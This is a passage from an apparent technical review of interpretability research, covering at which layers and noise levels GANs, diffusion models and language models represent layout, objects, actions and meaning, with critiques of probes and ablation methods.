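A unit may match trees without helping to draw them. To test this, Bau and colleagues set to zero the 20 units that best matched trees in layer 4 of a generator of church pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. The generator had apparently computed parts of the building that the trees hid.

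Forcing units on has a less uniform effect. Activating the 20 door units, which are in the same layer, worked well for adding doors to buildings, especially in place of a window, but hardly ever added one to trees or sky. The new doors varied in size and style to suit the building. In 2018, Bau and colleagues traced the effect of activating these units through the later layers. The change grew until layer 12, and in the last layer before the output it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

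Whether a door appears still depends on the layers after layer 4, which combine the door with its surroundings and may suppress it. This is a problem for the simplest version of the middle view, in which the network fixes the content early and the late layers only render it.

Some objects also resist removal. The 2018 study measured how strongly a set of units U causes a concept c by comparing pictures with those units forced on and forced off:

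effect(U → c) = E[area of c with U on] − E[area of c with U off]

E is the average over random pictures and positions. For each kind of object, the researchers searched for a set of 20 units with a large effect. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off such a set removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and fewer but seldom disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms.

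Bau and colleagues suggest that some objects are hard to remove because the training pictures almost always include them. Nearly every conference room has chairs, so the generator has had little need to produce one without them. A simpler explanation is that such objects depend on more than 20 units. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in a single layer matched tables or parts of tables, so removing 20 of them would leave 11. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

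A more recent study did remove an object that is always present. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) switched off many combinations of filters in a small face generator and averaged each filter's contribution to every pixel. They then removed whole clusters of filters with similar contributions. Without the cluster for teeth, a smiling face closed its lips and still looked realistic. Without the clusters for both teeth and eyes, the face had a dark patch where the eyes should have been. Faces without eyes must be at least as rare in the training pictures as conference rooms without chairs, so rarity alone does not explain why chairs persist.

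### Changing one layer of StyleGAN at a time

Unit matching works for things with an outline, but not for properties such as camera angle or lighting. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, developed a method that handles both. They applied it mainly to StyleGAN, which differs from Progressive GAN in how the random numbers enter. A small network first turns them into a code w. Each layer ℓ of the generator then receives its own linear transformation of that code:

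y_ℓ = A_ℓ w + b_ℓ

A researcher can therefore change the code at one layer and leave it alone at the others. The method has four steps.

1. Generate 500,000 pictures and score them with existing image classifiers. One classifier estimates the layout of the room, another recognises the type of scene, and a third scores 102 attributes, such as "wood" or "indoor lighting". The colour scheme comes from a count of the hues in the picture.
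2. For each concept, take the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest. Train a linear classifier to separate their codes. The result is a flat boundary in the space of codes, and a vector n_i of length 1 that points straight across it.
3. Move the code of a new picture a fixed distance λ in the direction n_i and generate the picture again.
4. Score the new picture with the same classifier and record how much the score has risen.

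Over K pictures, the average rise for concept i is:

Δs_i = (1/K) Σ_k max(F_i(G(z_k + λn_i)) − F_i(G(z_k)), 0)

G is the generator, z_k is the code of picture k, and F_i is the classifier's score for the concept. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 pictures and set λ to 2. To study a single layer, they replaced z with y_ℓ and changed only that layer's code.

In a layer-by-layer test of a StyleGAN with 14 convolutional layers, which generates bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, each type of concept responded most strongly in a different range of layers. In a separate test, 20 people looked at pictures edited at different depths and chose the group of layers that best suited each concept.

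| Type of concept | Layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth | People who chose this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 0–0.14 | 95% |
| Objects | 2–5 | 0.14–0.43 | 90% |
| Attributes | 6–11 | 0.43–0.86 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 0.86–1 | 75% |

The remaining votes all went to a neighbouring group, so people saw much the same order as the classifiers measured. The range for objects agrees well with the peak at 0.33 in Progressive GAN. When the researchers changed a living room into a bedroom, the sofa turned into a bed and pillows, while the ceiling, the floor and a lamp stayed in place.

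The choice of layer mattered more than the direction of the change. Moving the code at the bottom two layers changed only the layout, whether the direction was the one for objects, indoor lighting or colour. Moving it towards more indoor lighting at every layer changed the furniture as well as the lighting, but the same move at only layers 6 to 11 changed just the lighting.

These ranges are the layers where changing the code w changes the concept. They don't show at which depth a probe could best read the concept from the activations, because every layer receives a version of the same code and the boundary comes from that code.

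### Why an accurate probe was not enough

The second step of the method produces a linear probe for every concept. To test whether a probe's accuracy is enough to measure what the generator represents, Yang and colleagues ranked the scene attributes of a bedroom StyleGAN in three ways.

Ranking the attributes by how many pictures had them put "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area" at the top. These are true of almost all bedrooms, so the generator cannot vary them. Ranking by probe accuracy hardly distinguished the attributes, since even the worst probe, for "railroad", was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by Δs_i favoured attributes that differ between bedrooms, such as "wood" and "indoor lighting", and also picked out the less common "cluttered space".

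A probe can succeed on "railroad" because the image classifier gives every bedroom some score for it. Some bedrooms score slightly higher for irrelevant reasons, and the probe learns to predict those differences. A control with shuffled labels would not reveal this mistake, just as it would not reveal that a horse probe had learned to recognise grass.

Re-scoring has weaknesses too. It relies on the same classifiers that supplied the labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the less accurate ones lead to poor boundaries. The formula also replaces every fall in the score with zero. If a change raised the score by 0.1 in half the pictures and lowered it by 0.1 in the other half, Δs_i would be 0.05, even though the average effect is zero. Small positive values therefore mean little, but replacing falls with zero can't easily explain the clear order in the table.

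### Whether the design produces the order

A more serious objection is that the order from layout to colour may come from StyleGAN's architecture, and so be little evidence of how networks in general arrange concepts. StyleGAN's engineers fed the code into every layer, and they had already reported that early layers control coarse properties and late layers fine ones.

He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, worked out how far the architecture alone could account for the order. They calculated how wide an area of the finished picture a single position in a given layer can influence:

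width = 1 + Σ_j (k_j − 1) p_j

The sum runs over all layers from the given one to the output. The filter in layer j is k_j positions wide, and each position entering that layer corresponds to p_j pixels of the output. In a StyleGAN2 that makes 256 by 256 pixel pictures, the layers are numbered 0 to 12 and all filters are 3 positions wide. The width is 1 + 2×2 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 11 pixels at layer 10, 59 pixels at layer 6 and 251 pixels at layer 2. The faces in He and colleagues' pictures were about 142 pixels wide on average, so they predicted that only the early layers could rotate a head.

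To test this, He and colleagues built an editor that copies the pose and expression of one face to another by adjusting the codes of StyleGAN2, and restricted it to different ranges of layers. It copied pose best with layers 0 to 2, with an error of 0.67, but the error in expression was 0.028, compared with 0.016 with layers 0 to 7. With layers 6 to 11, the error in expression rose to 0.033. The pose results did not fully match the prediction. The late layers should have had less control over pose, but the error was lower with layers 6 to 11 (0.84) than with layers 3 to 6 (1.21). They explain that the late layers matched the pose by tearing the face apart.

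Progressive GAN partly answers the objection. It receives its random code only at the first layer, so Yang and colleagues could not apply their layer-by-layer test to it. But its units still match objects around layers 4 to 7 and materials, edges and colours later, and Xu and Zheng's probing also places its richest layers near the middle. Objects can therefore come before surfaces even when the code isn't fed into every layer. BigGAN, in which attributes respond best in the upper six of 12 layers, can't be used to answer the objection because it also receives its code at every layer.

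The face generator that Dixit and colleagues studied also receives random numbers only at the start. Its later filters contribute edges and textures, as the middle view predicts, but filters in the first of its six layers already contribute to high-level facial features. This may be a difference of method, because a filter can affect the whole face without its activations matching any part of it. Removing such a filter can reveal an influence that unit matching misses. The description also rests on a few example filters per layer, which is weak evidence for an exact depth.

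The part of the objection about size still applies to both generators. Both start with a small grid and enlarge it step by step, so large structures have to come first whatever the network learns. The StyleGAN results fit an ordering by size at least as well as an ordering by abstraction. For example, layout comes before objects, and a wall is larger than a bed, but the wall's position is hardly more abstract than the bed.

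### What newer measurements add

In a 2026 study, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues removed the dependence on image classifiers by training a StyleGAN2 on computer-made pictures, for which every label was known from the start. The 10,080 pictures showed painted objects and combined 20 shapes, four kinds of illumination, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three painting styles. A second network, the encoder, learned to convert each picture into 16 codes, one per layer, from which the generator could rebuild it.

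For each layer, they estimated how much information its code X gives about a property Y once the other properties Z are known. They then subtracted the amount that appears when the labels are shuffled:

corrected information = I(X;Y|Z) − average of I(X;Y_shuffled|Z)

Shape and illumination were in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A linear regression on the layer 6 code ranked the pictures by gloss almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97).

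Illumination appears in early layers in the newer study, whereas "indoor lighting" responded best in the second half of the earlier StyleGAN. The two labels probably describe different things, since illumination in the newer study includes the direction of the light, which changes the shading of an object's whole surface. Both studies found the same general order, from shape to colour, but both used generators that take a code at every layer. The newer study therefore strengthens the measurement but does not resolve the objection about design.

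*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) tests the rendering half of the middle view in another kind of network, a decoder that turns an image encoder's features back into pixels. Linear probes recovered the final-layer activations of the encoder DINOv3 almost as well after the decoder's first, purely linear step as at the start, and then steadily worse through its eight non-linear blocks. Diffusion models trained to generate the activations at these stages produced the best pictures at the linear step and poorer ones at each later stage.

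This decoder starts from features that are already rich in meaning, so the peak is at its input and there is no earlier rise to observe. The probes also predicted another network's activations rather than human-labelled concepts. Within those limits, the probes directly measured how abstract content becomes harder to read linearly as a network turns it into pixels, which unit matching in GANs could only suggest.

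## Diffusion models, where a concept has a depth and a noise level

A GAN generator makes its picture in a single pass, so a layer's depth is enough to specify where a probe can read a concept. A diffusion model runs the same layers at every noise level, and a probe that works on a layer when the input is almost pure noise may fail when the picture is nearly finished. Each probe result therefore applies to a particular layer at a particular noise level.

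In many recent models the noisy input is a simple mixture:

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε

Here z_0 is the picture or video in compressed form, ε is random noise, and the noise level t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The network f receives the mixture, the noise level and a text prompt c. Training minimises the squared error

E ‖f(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z_0)‖²

so the network has to work out which part of the mixture is noise and which is picture. Other models mix the two in different proportions and estimate only the noise. Studies usually give the noise level as a percentage of the steps between a clean picture and pure noise, so an input at 60% may be noisier in one model than in another.

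Researchers collect activations in two ways. Most take a real picture, add noise up to a chosen level and run the network once. Others record activations while the model generates a new picture and take their labels from the finished result, so the probe has to predict what the finished picture will show. With either method, each noise level usually needs its own probe. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, trained independent probes at 25%, 50% and 75% noise.

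Adding noise to a real picture can only remove information about it. If a probe still scores better at 60% noise than at 30%, the network must have put the remaining information into a form that the probe can use more easily.

### The U-Net and the diffusion transformer

Older image diffusion models, including the first versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, use a design called the U-Net. Stable Diffusion first compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image to a 64 by 64 grid. Four down-sampling blocks shrink the grid further, a bottleneck block works on the smallest grid, and four up-sampling blocks enlarge it again. Skip connections carry activations from the down-sampling blocks directly to the up-sampling blocks that work at the same grid size.

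The first half of a U-Net thus resembles a classifier, and the second half resembles a GAN generator. But skip connections let information bypass the bottleneck. This makes relative depth harder to interpret, because an up-sampling block receives activations from both the block just before it and a much earlier one.

Newer diffusion models mostly use a diffusion transformer, which works on patches of the compressed picture, much as a vision transformer works on patches of an image. The grid of patches stays the same size in every layer, so differences in what probes can read at different depths cannot come from changes in grid size, as they might in a GAN or a U-Net.

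### Findings from Stable Diffusion

Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, found that the bottleneck is not the place to look for concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Early work on smaller diffusion models had suggested that it was, after finding directions with a clear meaning in the bottleneck's activations. Linhardt and colleagues used photographs of 1,854 objects, for which people had answered millions of questions about which of three objects was the odd one out. Other researchers had condensed the answers into 45 named dimensions, several of them colours. Linhardt and colleagues averaged each block's activations over all positions and trained a linear regression to predict each object's values on the 45 dimensions.

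At 20% noise, the regression predicted most dimensions best from the second up-sampling block, the seventh of nine. Red, green and yellow were easier to decode at shallower blocks. The other concepts followed much the same curve, so there was little sign that abstract concepts peak at a different depth from concrete ones. Most scores held steady up to about 40% noise and then fell.

The second up-sampling block also matched people's choices best when the researchers picked the odd one out directly from the activations, without a regression. Its choices in Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched people's only 43.3% of the time. Guessing gives 33.3%, and people disagree with each other so often that no model could exceed about 67%.

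The text prompt can distort such measurements. When Linhardt and colleagues used a prompt that named the object, agreement with people hardly changed with the noise level, because the network could identify the object from the text. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model trained on Stable Diffusion's activations could learn to extract the prompt from them. A probe could do the same, so studies of depth generally use an empty or generic prompt.

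The best pair of depth and noise level also depends on how fine the categories are. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few (here 32) can be active at once. Many of these features match a recognisable pattern. For each feature, Kim and colleagues took the ten pictures that activated it most and measured how much their class labels varied. A lower number means a purer feature.

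| Block | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 (everyday categories) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First up-sampling | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second up-sampling | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third up-sampling | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

By this measure, the second up-sampling block is best for telling breeds apart and the bottleneck is best for coarser categories. But the measure is crude, because it is a standard deviation of class numbers and breeds are numbered arbitrarily. Ten pictures drawn at random from 37 breeds would score about 10, and the purities for pets are all close to that.

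Kim and colleagues also trained small convolutional classifiers on the activations, which give firmer evidence. Accuracy on pet breeds was 70.0% at the bottleneck and 88.6% at the second up-sampling block, then dropped sharply at the third. The second up-sampling block was also best for the coarser categories of Caltech-101, but by a smaller margin. These results support the claim that coarse categories lose less accuracy at the bottleneck than fine ones do, but not the rest of the claim about coarse categories.

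The two methods agree that finer categories are best read at lower noise. On Kim and colleagues' noise scale of 0 to 1,000, features were purest at 25 for pets and at 200 for Caltech-101. The classifiers also worked best with less noise for breeds and aircraft types than for everyday categories. A likely reason is that noise hides fine details first, so the markings of a breed disappear while the outline of a sailing ship is still visible.

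Results also depend on the task when activations are used to answer questions about pictures. Agarwal and colleagues connected activations from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to a language model and tested the combined system on several question sets. On open-ended questions, activations from an up-sampling block scored 45.3, compared with 33.4 for the corresponding down-sampling block. The score on these questions was highest at a noise level of 50 out of 1,000 and fell to 29.8 at 500. On a set of visual puzzles, accuracy stayed between 36.5% and 37.4% at every noise level.

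Kim and colleagues also tested an early diffusion transformer, DiT, and found the purest features for pets in block 14, in the middle of the network. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) cites a similar result from REPA, a study of diffusion transformers in which semantic content was easiest to read at an intermediate layer. Classifiers for pet breeds reached 88.6% accuracy with either a block in the middle of DiT or a block three quarters of the way through a U-Net, so the two designs seem to differ more in where the information is than in how much of it a classifier can use.

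Noise level also matters in text diffusion models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) examined one that generates text by repairing corrupted tokens. Of the 50 features that best distinguished topics at layer 6, 74% became less informative as noise increased, while the sentiment features split almost evenly. The paper suggests that high-noise features capture coarse properties such as topic, but these counts don't fit that explanation well.

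### How early the composition is settled

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded activations during generation to find out when a picture's composition becomes predictable. They trained sparse autoencoders on three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4, at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They used a detection program to outline the objects in thousands of finished pictures, then labeled each feature with the names of the objects whose outlines it matched. For a new prompt, they predicted each object's outline by comparing the names of the most active features at each position with a noun from the prompt.

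At the first step, the outlines predicted from the bottleneck already overlapped with the finished objects, with an average intersection over union of about 0.26. The model's own estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable. The prompt specifies what to draw but seldom where, so the positions must come partly from the starting noise. Some of the overlap may also reflect the model's general tendencies, such as placing the main subject in the centre. By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as good as at the end.

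The composition could be read from all three blocks. The up-sampling block gave the most accurate outlines and the bottleneck the least accurate, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to the bottleneck's coarse grid. For composition, the choice of layer seems to matter less than the stage of generation.

They also changed the features at the bottleneck. In the early stage, this let them confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, but attempts to impose a cartoon or painted style only rearranged the scene. In the middle stage, they could change the style but no longer move the objects. In the final stage, both kinds of change altered only small details of texture. The early changes had to be strong, probably because the skip connections let the original information bypass the bottleneck.

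This order resembles the one in StyleGAN, where the first layers control layout and later layers control surface properties. In a diffusion model, however, the order appears across the steps of generation, and every step uses all the layers, so it does not show whether layout comes before style within a single pass.

### Swapping activations layer by layer

Replacing the activations of a single layer is one way to study the order within the network. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, generated one picture with Stable Diffusion, stored its activations, and inserted some of them at the same place in the network while generating a second picture. Replacing the bottleneck's activations had almost no visible effect. Replacing a group of skip connections roughly halfway into the down-sampling part gave the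 second picture the layout of the first. For example, a picture of a zebra kept its stripes and colours but took on the outline of an elephant and its savannah.

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, reports the same experiment for every layer of several models. Almost all the models had at least one layer that controlled the picture's structure, one that controlled its content, and one that controlled its surface details and colours. This was true of both diffusion transformers and U-Nets.

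However, the positions of these layers differ greatly between models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the content layers come after the surface layers, whereas in most other models they come before. The most influential layers are late in the down-sampling half of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early up-sampling blocks of Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the up-sampling half of Kandinsky. The evidence is mainly pictures judged by eye, which is enough to tell an elephant's outline from a zebra's stripes but not to determine an exact depth.

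These results weaken the idea that every image generator must handle layout first, then content, then surface as depth increases. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model receives a full-sized grid at every step, so it doesn't have to draw large structures first and can divide the work among its layers differently. Swapping also measures a layer's influence on the picture, which may peak at a different depth from decodability. In Stable Diffusion 2, the most influential layers come before the bottleneck, but the concepts that Linhardt and colleagues tested were easiest to decode after it.

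### Gen4U: a map of two video models

*Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, July 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides the most detailed recent map across both depth and noise level, in much larger models. It compares two video generators, Google's Veo3 and the open-weight Wan 2.2. Earlier studies had concluded that video diffusion models represent geometry well but meaning poorly.

Their first measure, mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, tests whether the diffusion model groups videos in the same way as another network. It has four steps.

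1. Add noise to 1,024 captioned videos and run them through the diffusion model with a generic prompt. At one layer and one noise level, average the activations over all positions and frames, so that each video has one vector.
2. Run the captions through the language model Gemma 2, which gives one vector per caption.
3. For each video i, list the ten videos with the most similar activations, X_i, and the ten videos with the most similar captions, Y_i.
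4. Calculate the average share of videos that appear in both lists.

With N videos and lists of length k, the score is:

A = (1/N) Σ_i |X_i ∩ Y_i| / k

If the lists always agree, the score is 1. Two random lists of ten would share about 1% of their entries. The measure requires no training, so the score cannot come from a probe memorising its labels. But it does not test any particular concept, since videos may be neighbours due to a shared object, action or setting.

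King and colleagues therefore also trained probes to recognise 174 kinds of action in short videos. Many of these actions differ only in the movement, such as pouring something and pretending to pour it. Other probes estimated distances from the camera and the camera's movement.

| Model | Measurement | Best relative depth | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | Alignment with captions | about 0.25 | 60% |
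| Veo3 | Alignment with captions | two peaks, one early and one late | 60% |
| Veo3 | Actions, linear probe | about 0.7 | about 60% |
| Veo3 | Actions, attention probe | about 0.8 | about 30% |
| Veo3 | Distance from the camera | about 0.8 | 30% |
| Veo3 | Camera movement | about 0.75 | 60% |

Wan 2.2 and Veo3 both aligned best with the captions at 60% noise, and the same noise level was best for alignment with two networks trained to recognise images and videos. The two models share this best noise level even though their alignment changes with depth in very different ways. In Wan 2.2, alignment rises to a single peak a quarter of the way through the network, while in Veo3 it rises, dips in the middle and rises again.

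King and colleagues suggest that Veo3 compresses its activations in the middle layers and then expands them again, as some large transformers do. Its activations do look noisier about halfway through, but the researchers leave a proper test to future work. The comparison also cannot explain why Wan 2.2 has only one peak, because the two models were built and trained separately. Veo3 is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on it.

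Veo3 has a fairly narrow range of depths that suits both actions and geometry, whereas tracking and segmentation often peaked at quite different depths in the image encoders that Bolya and colleagues compared. Actions were also far easier to read from Veo3 than from earlier diffusion models. An attention probe trained on data with some extra variation reached 72.6% accuracy on Veo3's activations, compared with 59.7% for an older video diffusion model. The old conclusion that such models capture little meaning therefore does not hold for Veo3. Its activations were still weak for describing photographs. A captioning system scored at most 102.0 with them, compared with 118.5 with those of an encoder trained to match images with text.

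Even the best single pair of layer and noise level misses some useful information. In a smaller test, a linear classifier reached 17.0% accuracy on actions with the best pair and 21.9% with a weighted sum of activations from 12 layers at four noise levels, even though the sum itself had only 48 adjustable weights, which the researchers had fitted to match captions rather than actions.

### What the gap between the two probes shows

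The linear and attention probes looked for the same actions in the same videos, yet they worked best at different pairs. The reason probably lies in how they combine positions. Let h_p be the activations at position p, counting every patch in every frame, and let P be the number of positions. In simplified form, the two probes compute:

linear: W (1/P) Σ_p h_p + b

attention: W Σ_p a_p h_p + b, where Σ_p a_p = 1

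The linear probe weights every position equally, while the attention probe calculates the weights a_p from the activations, so it can put most of the weight on a few positions.

Suppose a video has 1,000 positions, and only 10 of them show that a person is pretending to pour. Averaging over all the positions shrinks the difference between pretending and pouring to a hundredth of its size, and variation in the other 990 positions can easily hide it. An attention probe can give those 10 positions most of the weight. If information about an action is spread over the whole video, averaging loses little and may reduce random variation.

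On this account, the network at 60% noise represents the action in a broad form that remains after averaging. At 30% noise and slightly greater depth, the information is still present but is localized in particular patches, so a linear probe's lower score there doesn't mean the network has lost the concept. Any claim about the best noise level or depth must therefore specify the probe used.

A simpler explanation is that the attention probe is more powerful, with 6 million weights against 1 million. King and colleagues reply that a more powerful probe would do much better at every noise level, whereas at 90% noise the attention probe had little advantage in the early and middle layers. This is not conclusive because at 90% noise there may be too little information left for any probe to use. A better control would be a probe with 6 million weights that still averages over all positions. Position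 is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not fully rule out probe size.

Every probe's score fell sharply at the deepest layers. The fall occurs even when the right positions are chosen, so scattering alone is an unlikely cause. King and colleagues conclude that the network discards its abstract content to reconstruct the signal, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the content becomes hard to read. In a separate test, a linear readout generally reproduced the video's colours more accurately from deeper layers, which fits a change from content to appearance. This is good support for the rendering half of the middle view, and it comes from labelled actions rather than from another network's activations. The peak supports that view less well, because a relative depth of 0.7 or 0.8 is closer to the output than to the middle.

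### How text content reaches the image

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced where words become visual content in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that makes a picture in four steps. The model's first 19 layers keep text tokens and image patches in separate residual streams, which exchange information only through attention. The next 38 layers process text and image together.

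Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders to find readable features. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of a feedforward step from that step's input. They can then calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. They examined the inputs that most strongly activated selected features at three layers, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Features in the text stream | Features in the image stream |
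|---|---|---|
| 6 | Particular phrases, such as "taking a photograph" | Edges, grids and areas of colour |
| 12 | Personal names and quantities | Bicycles, hands, cat eyes, reflections and shadows |
| 18 | Mostly the marker that ends the text | Supporting surfaces, outlines and settings such as bathrooms |

Features tied to particular words become rare in the text stream, while the image stream gains objects and then whole scenes. Mazur and colleagues infer that the image stream has taken over the content of the prompt by layer 18. The inference is reasonable but rests on examples. At each layer, they chose 256 of the 49,152 features to display, using a score that favors strong and frequent activation. They call layer 18 late, but it is only a third of the way through the network, and the table does not cover the 38 layers that follow.

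The evidence for a transfer over the steps of generation is stronger. For 20 features in the image stream, Mazur and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's input came from text and how much from the image. The average text share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. The pattern was similar in FLUX.1 dev, which takes 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the change went only about halfway, and text still supplied 36% of the input at the lowest noise level tested.

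The researchers confirmed the pattern by suppressing the text features for "cat" at different steps. The cat disappeared from 72.2% of pictures when they did this during the first two steps, and from none when they did it during the last two. In an example with a watercolour style, early suppression removed the style, while late suppression did not visibly change the picture.

The watercolour example seems to conflict with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that style can be changed in the middle stage but not in the early one, but the two experiments changed different things. Mazur and colleagues removed information from the text stream, which has little effect on the image in later steps. Tinaz and colleagues added a style directly to the activations that represent the image. Changing the text may therefore stop affecting a concept while changing the image activations still affects it.

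Information can be readable in a diffusion model's text stream but have little effect on the image. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features that represented emptiness, yet the model left out the cat in only 8.75% of pictures. Amplifying those features raised the figure to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

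## Language models: where meaning can be read between input and output tokens

A language model's input and output are both tokens. The network looks up each input token in a table of vectors called embeddings, and that embedding is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

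start: h_0 = E[x_t]

end: scores = U h_L

Here x_t is the token at position t, E is the embedding table, L is the number of layers and U is the output matrix. The network's input and output are both particular tokens, so the middle view predicts that meaning is easiest to read in the layers between them.

At each position, an autoregressive model takes in one token and predicts the next. At "Paris" in "Paris is old", the input is "Paris" and the output should give "is" a high score. BERT is an encoder trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so its output at each position is about the word at that same position. A result about depth in one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other.

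### The order of tasks in BERT

Much of the early work on depth used BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested it on eight labelling tasks. Some concerned grammar, such as naming a word's part of speech. Others concerned meaning, such as coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, so they gave the probe a weighted mixture of all of them:

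h = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_ℓ

Training fits the weights s_ℓ, which add up to 1, together with the scale γ and the probe. A task's centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights, Σ_ℓ ℓ s_ℓ.

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in score when layer ℓ becomes available, the "expected layer" of a task is:

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

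Both measures gave much the same order. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language-processing software performed these steps in a similar sequence.

The two measures agreed much less about depth. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a probe can label many examples correctly from shallow cues in early layers, whereas hard examples need later layers. For some tasks about meaning, the weights were almost equal across the network, so the average fell near layer 12 even though the weights didn't peak there.

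The order of two tasks by depth can also depend on the measure, as in this invented example with four layers. Each number is the percentage of correct answers from a probe that can use all layers up to the one given.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1.33 |
| B | 88 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 3.5 |

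Task A comes first when the tasks are ranked by expected layer, but task B comes first when they are ranked by onset depth with a threshold of 85%, because the probe for task B reaches 88% from the embeddings alone. The expected-layer formula leaves out whatever the probe can already solve at layer 0, which in BERT included 89% of part-of-speech tags.

The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's early layers labelled "toronto" as a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after probes on later layers had identified "toronto" as the thing that someone had "smoked", so the word's role in the sentence was resolved before the simpler matter of what type of name it was.

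*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch version of BERT, but with the information for each task spread over several layers. The most informative layers were generally early in the second half of the network, and mostly later in the Dutch model than in a multilingual model of the same design.

### Concept depth

In *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer of nine autoregressive models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Qwen families, which are now several generations old. They tested the probes on nine tasks with two possible answers each and concluded that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, at six relative depths in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model.

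| Task | First layer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in this country? | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Is this film review favourable? | 69.7 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| Is this factual statement true? (Counterfact) | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| Questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
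| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |

The tasks clearly differ in onset depth. A quarter of the way through the network, the probe for cities was almost perfect, while the probe for coin flips was close to chance. Peak depth differs much less. All five tasks scored highest at half depth, though cities scored equally high at a depth of 0.67. In Gemma-7B, StrategyQA and coin flips peaked later, at a depth of 0.67, but Counterfact still peaked at half depth.

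Accuracy also falls by different amounts after the peak, from 0.3 points for cities to 18 points for coin flips. One possible reason is that the late layers prepare the model's own answer, which is often wrong on hard tasks. When Jin and colleagues asked three chatbots the coin-flip questions directly, the chatbots averaged only 59% accuracy.

The claim about complexity is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues classed tasks as easy or complex by how early the probes succeeded. The results of their separate test with chatbots do not always match these classes. The chatbots were right about sarcasm only 66% of the time, although it is classed as an easy task.

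Without a baseline, the CommonClaim task, which is to judge whether a statement is commonly known to be true, also looks easier than it is. Jin and colleagues report that models already understand it in shallow layers. In the LLaMA 2 model, accuracy was 74.1% at the first layer and only 75.8% at half depth, but the F1 score rose from 0.03 to 0.52. The first-layer probe gave nearly every statement the more frequent label, so its accuracy was high even though the concept only became readable later.

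### How long the input word stays readable

If the middle of a language model mostly represents meaning, the exact input word should become harder to read there. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested this on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, and in six languages. At each layer, their probes predicted a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

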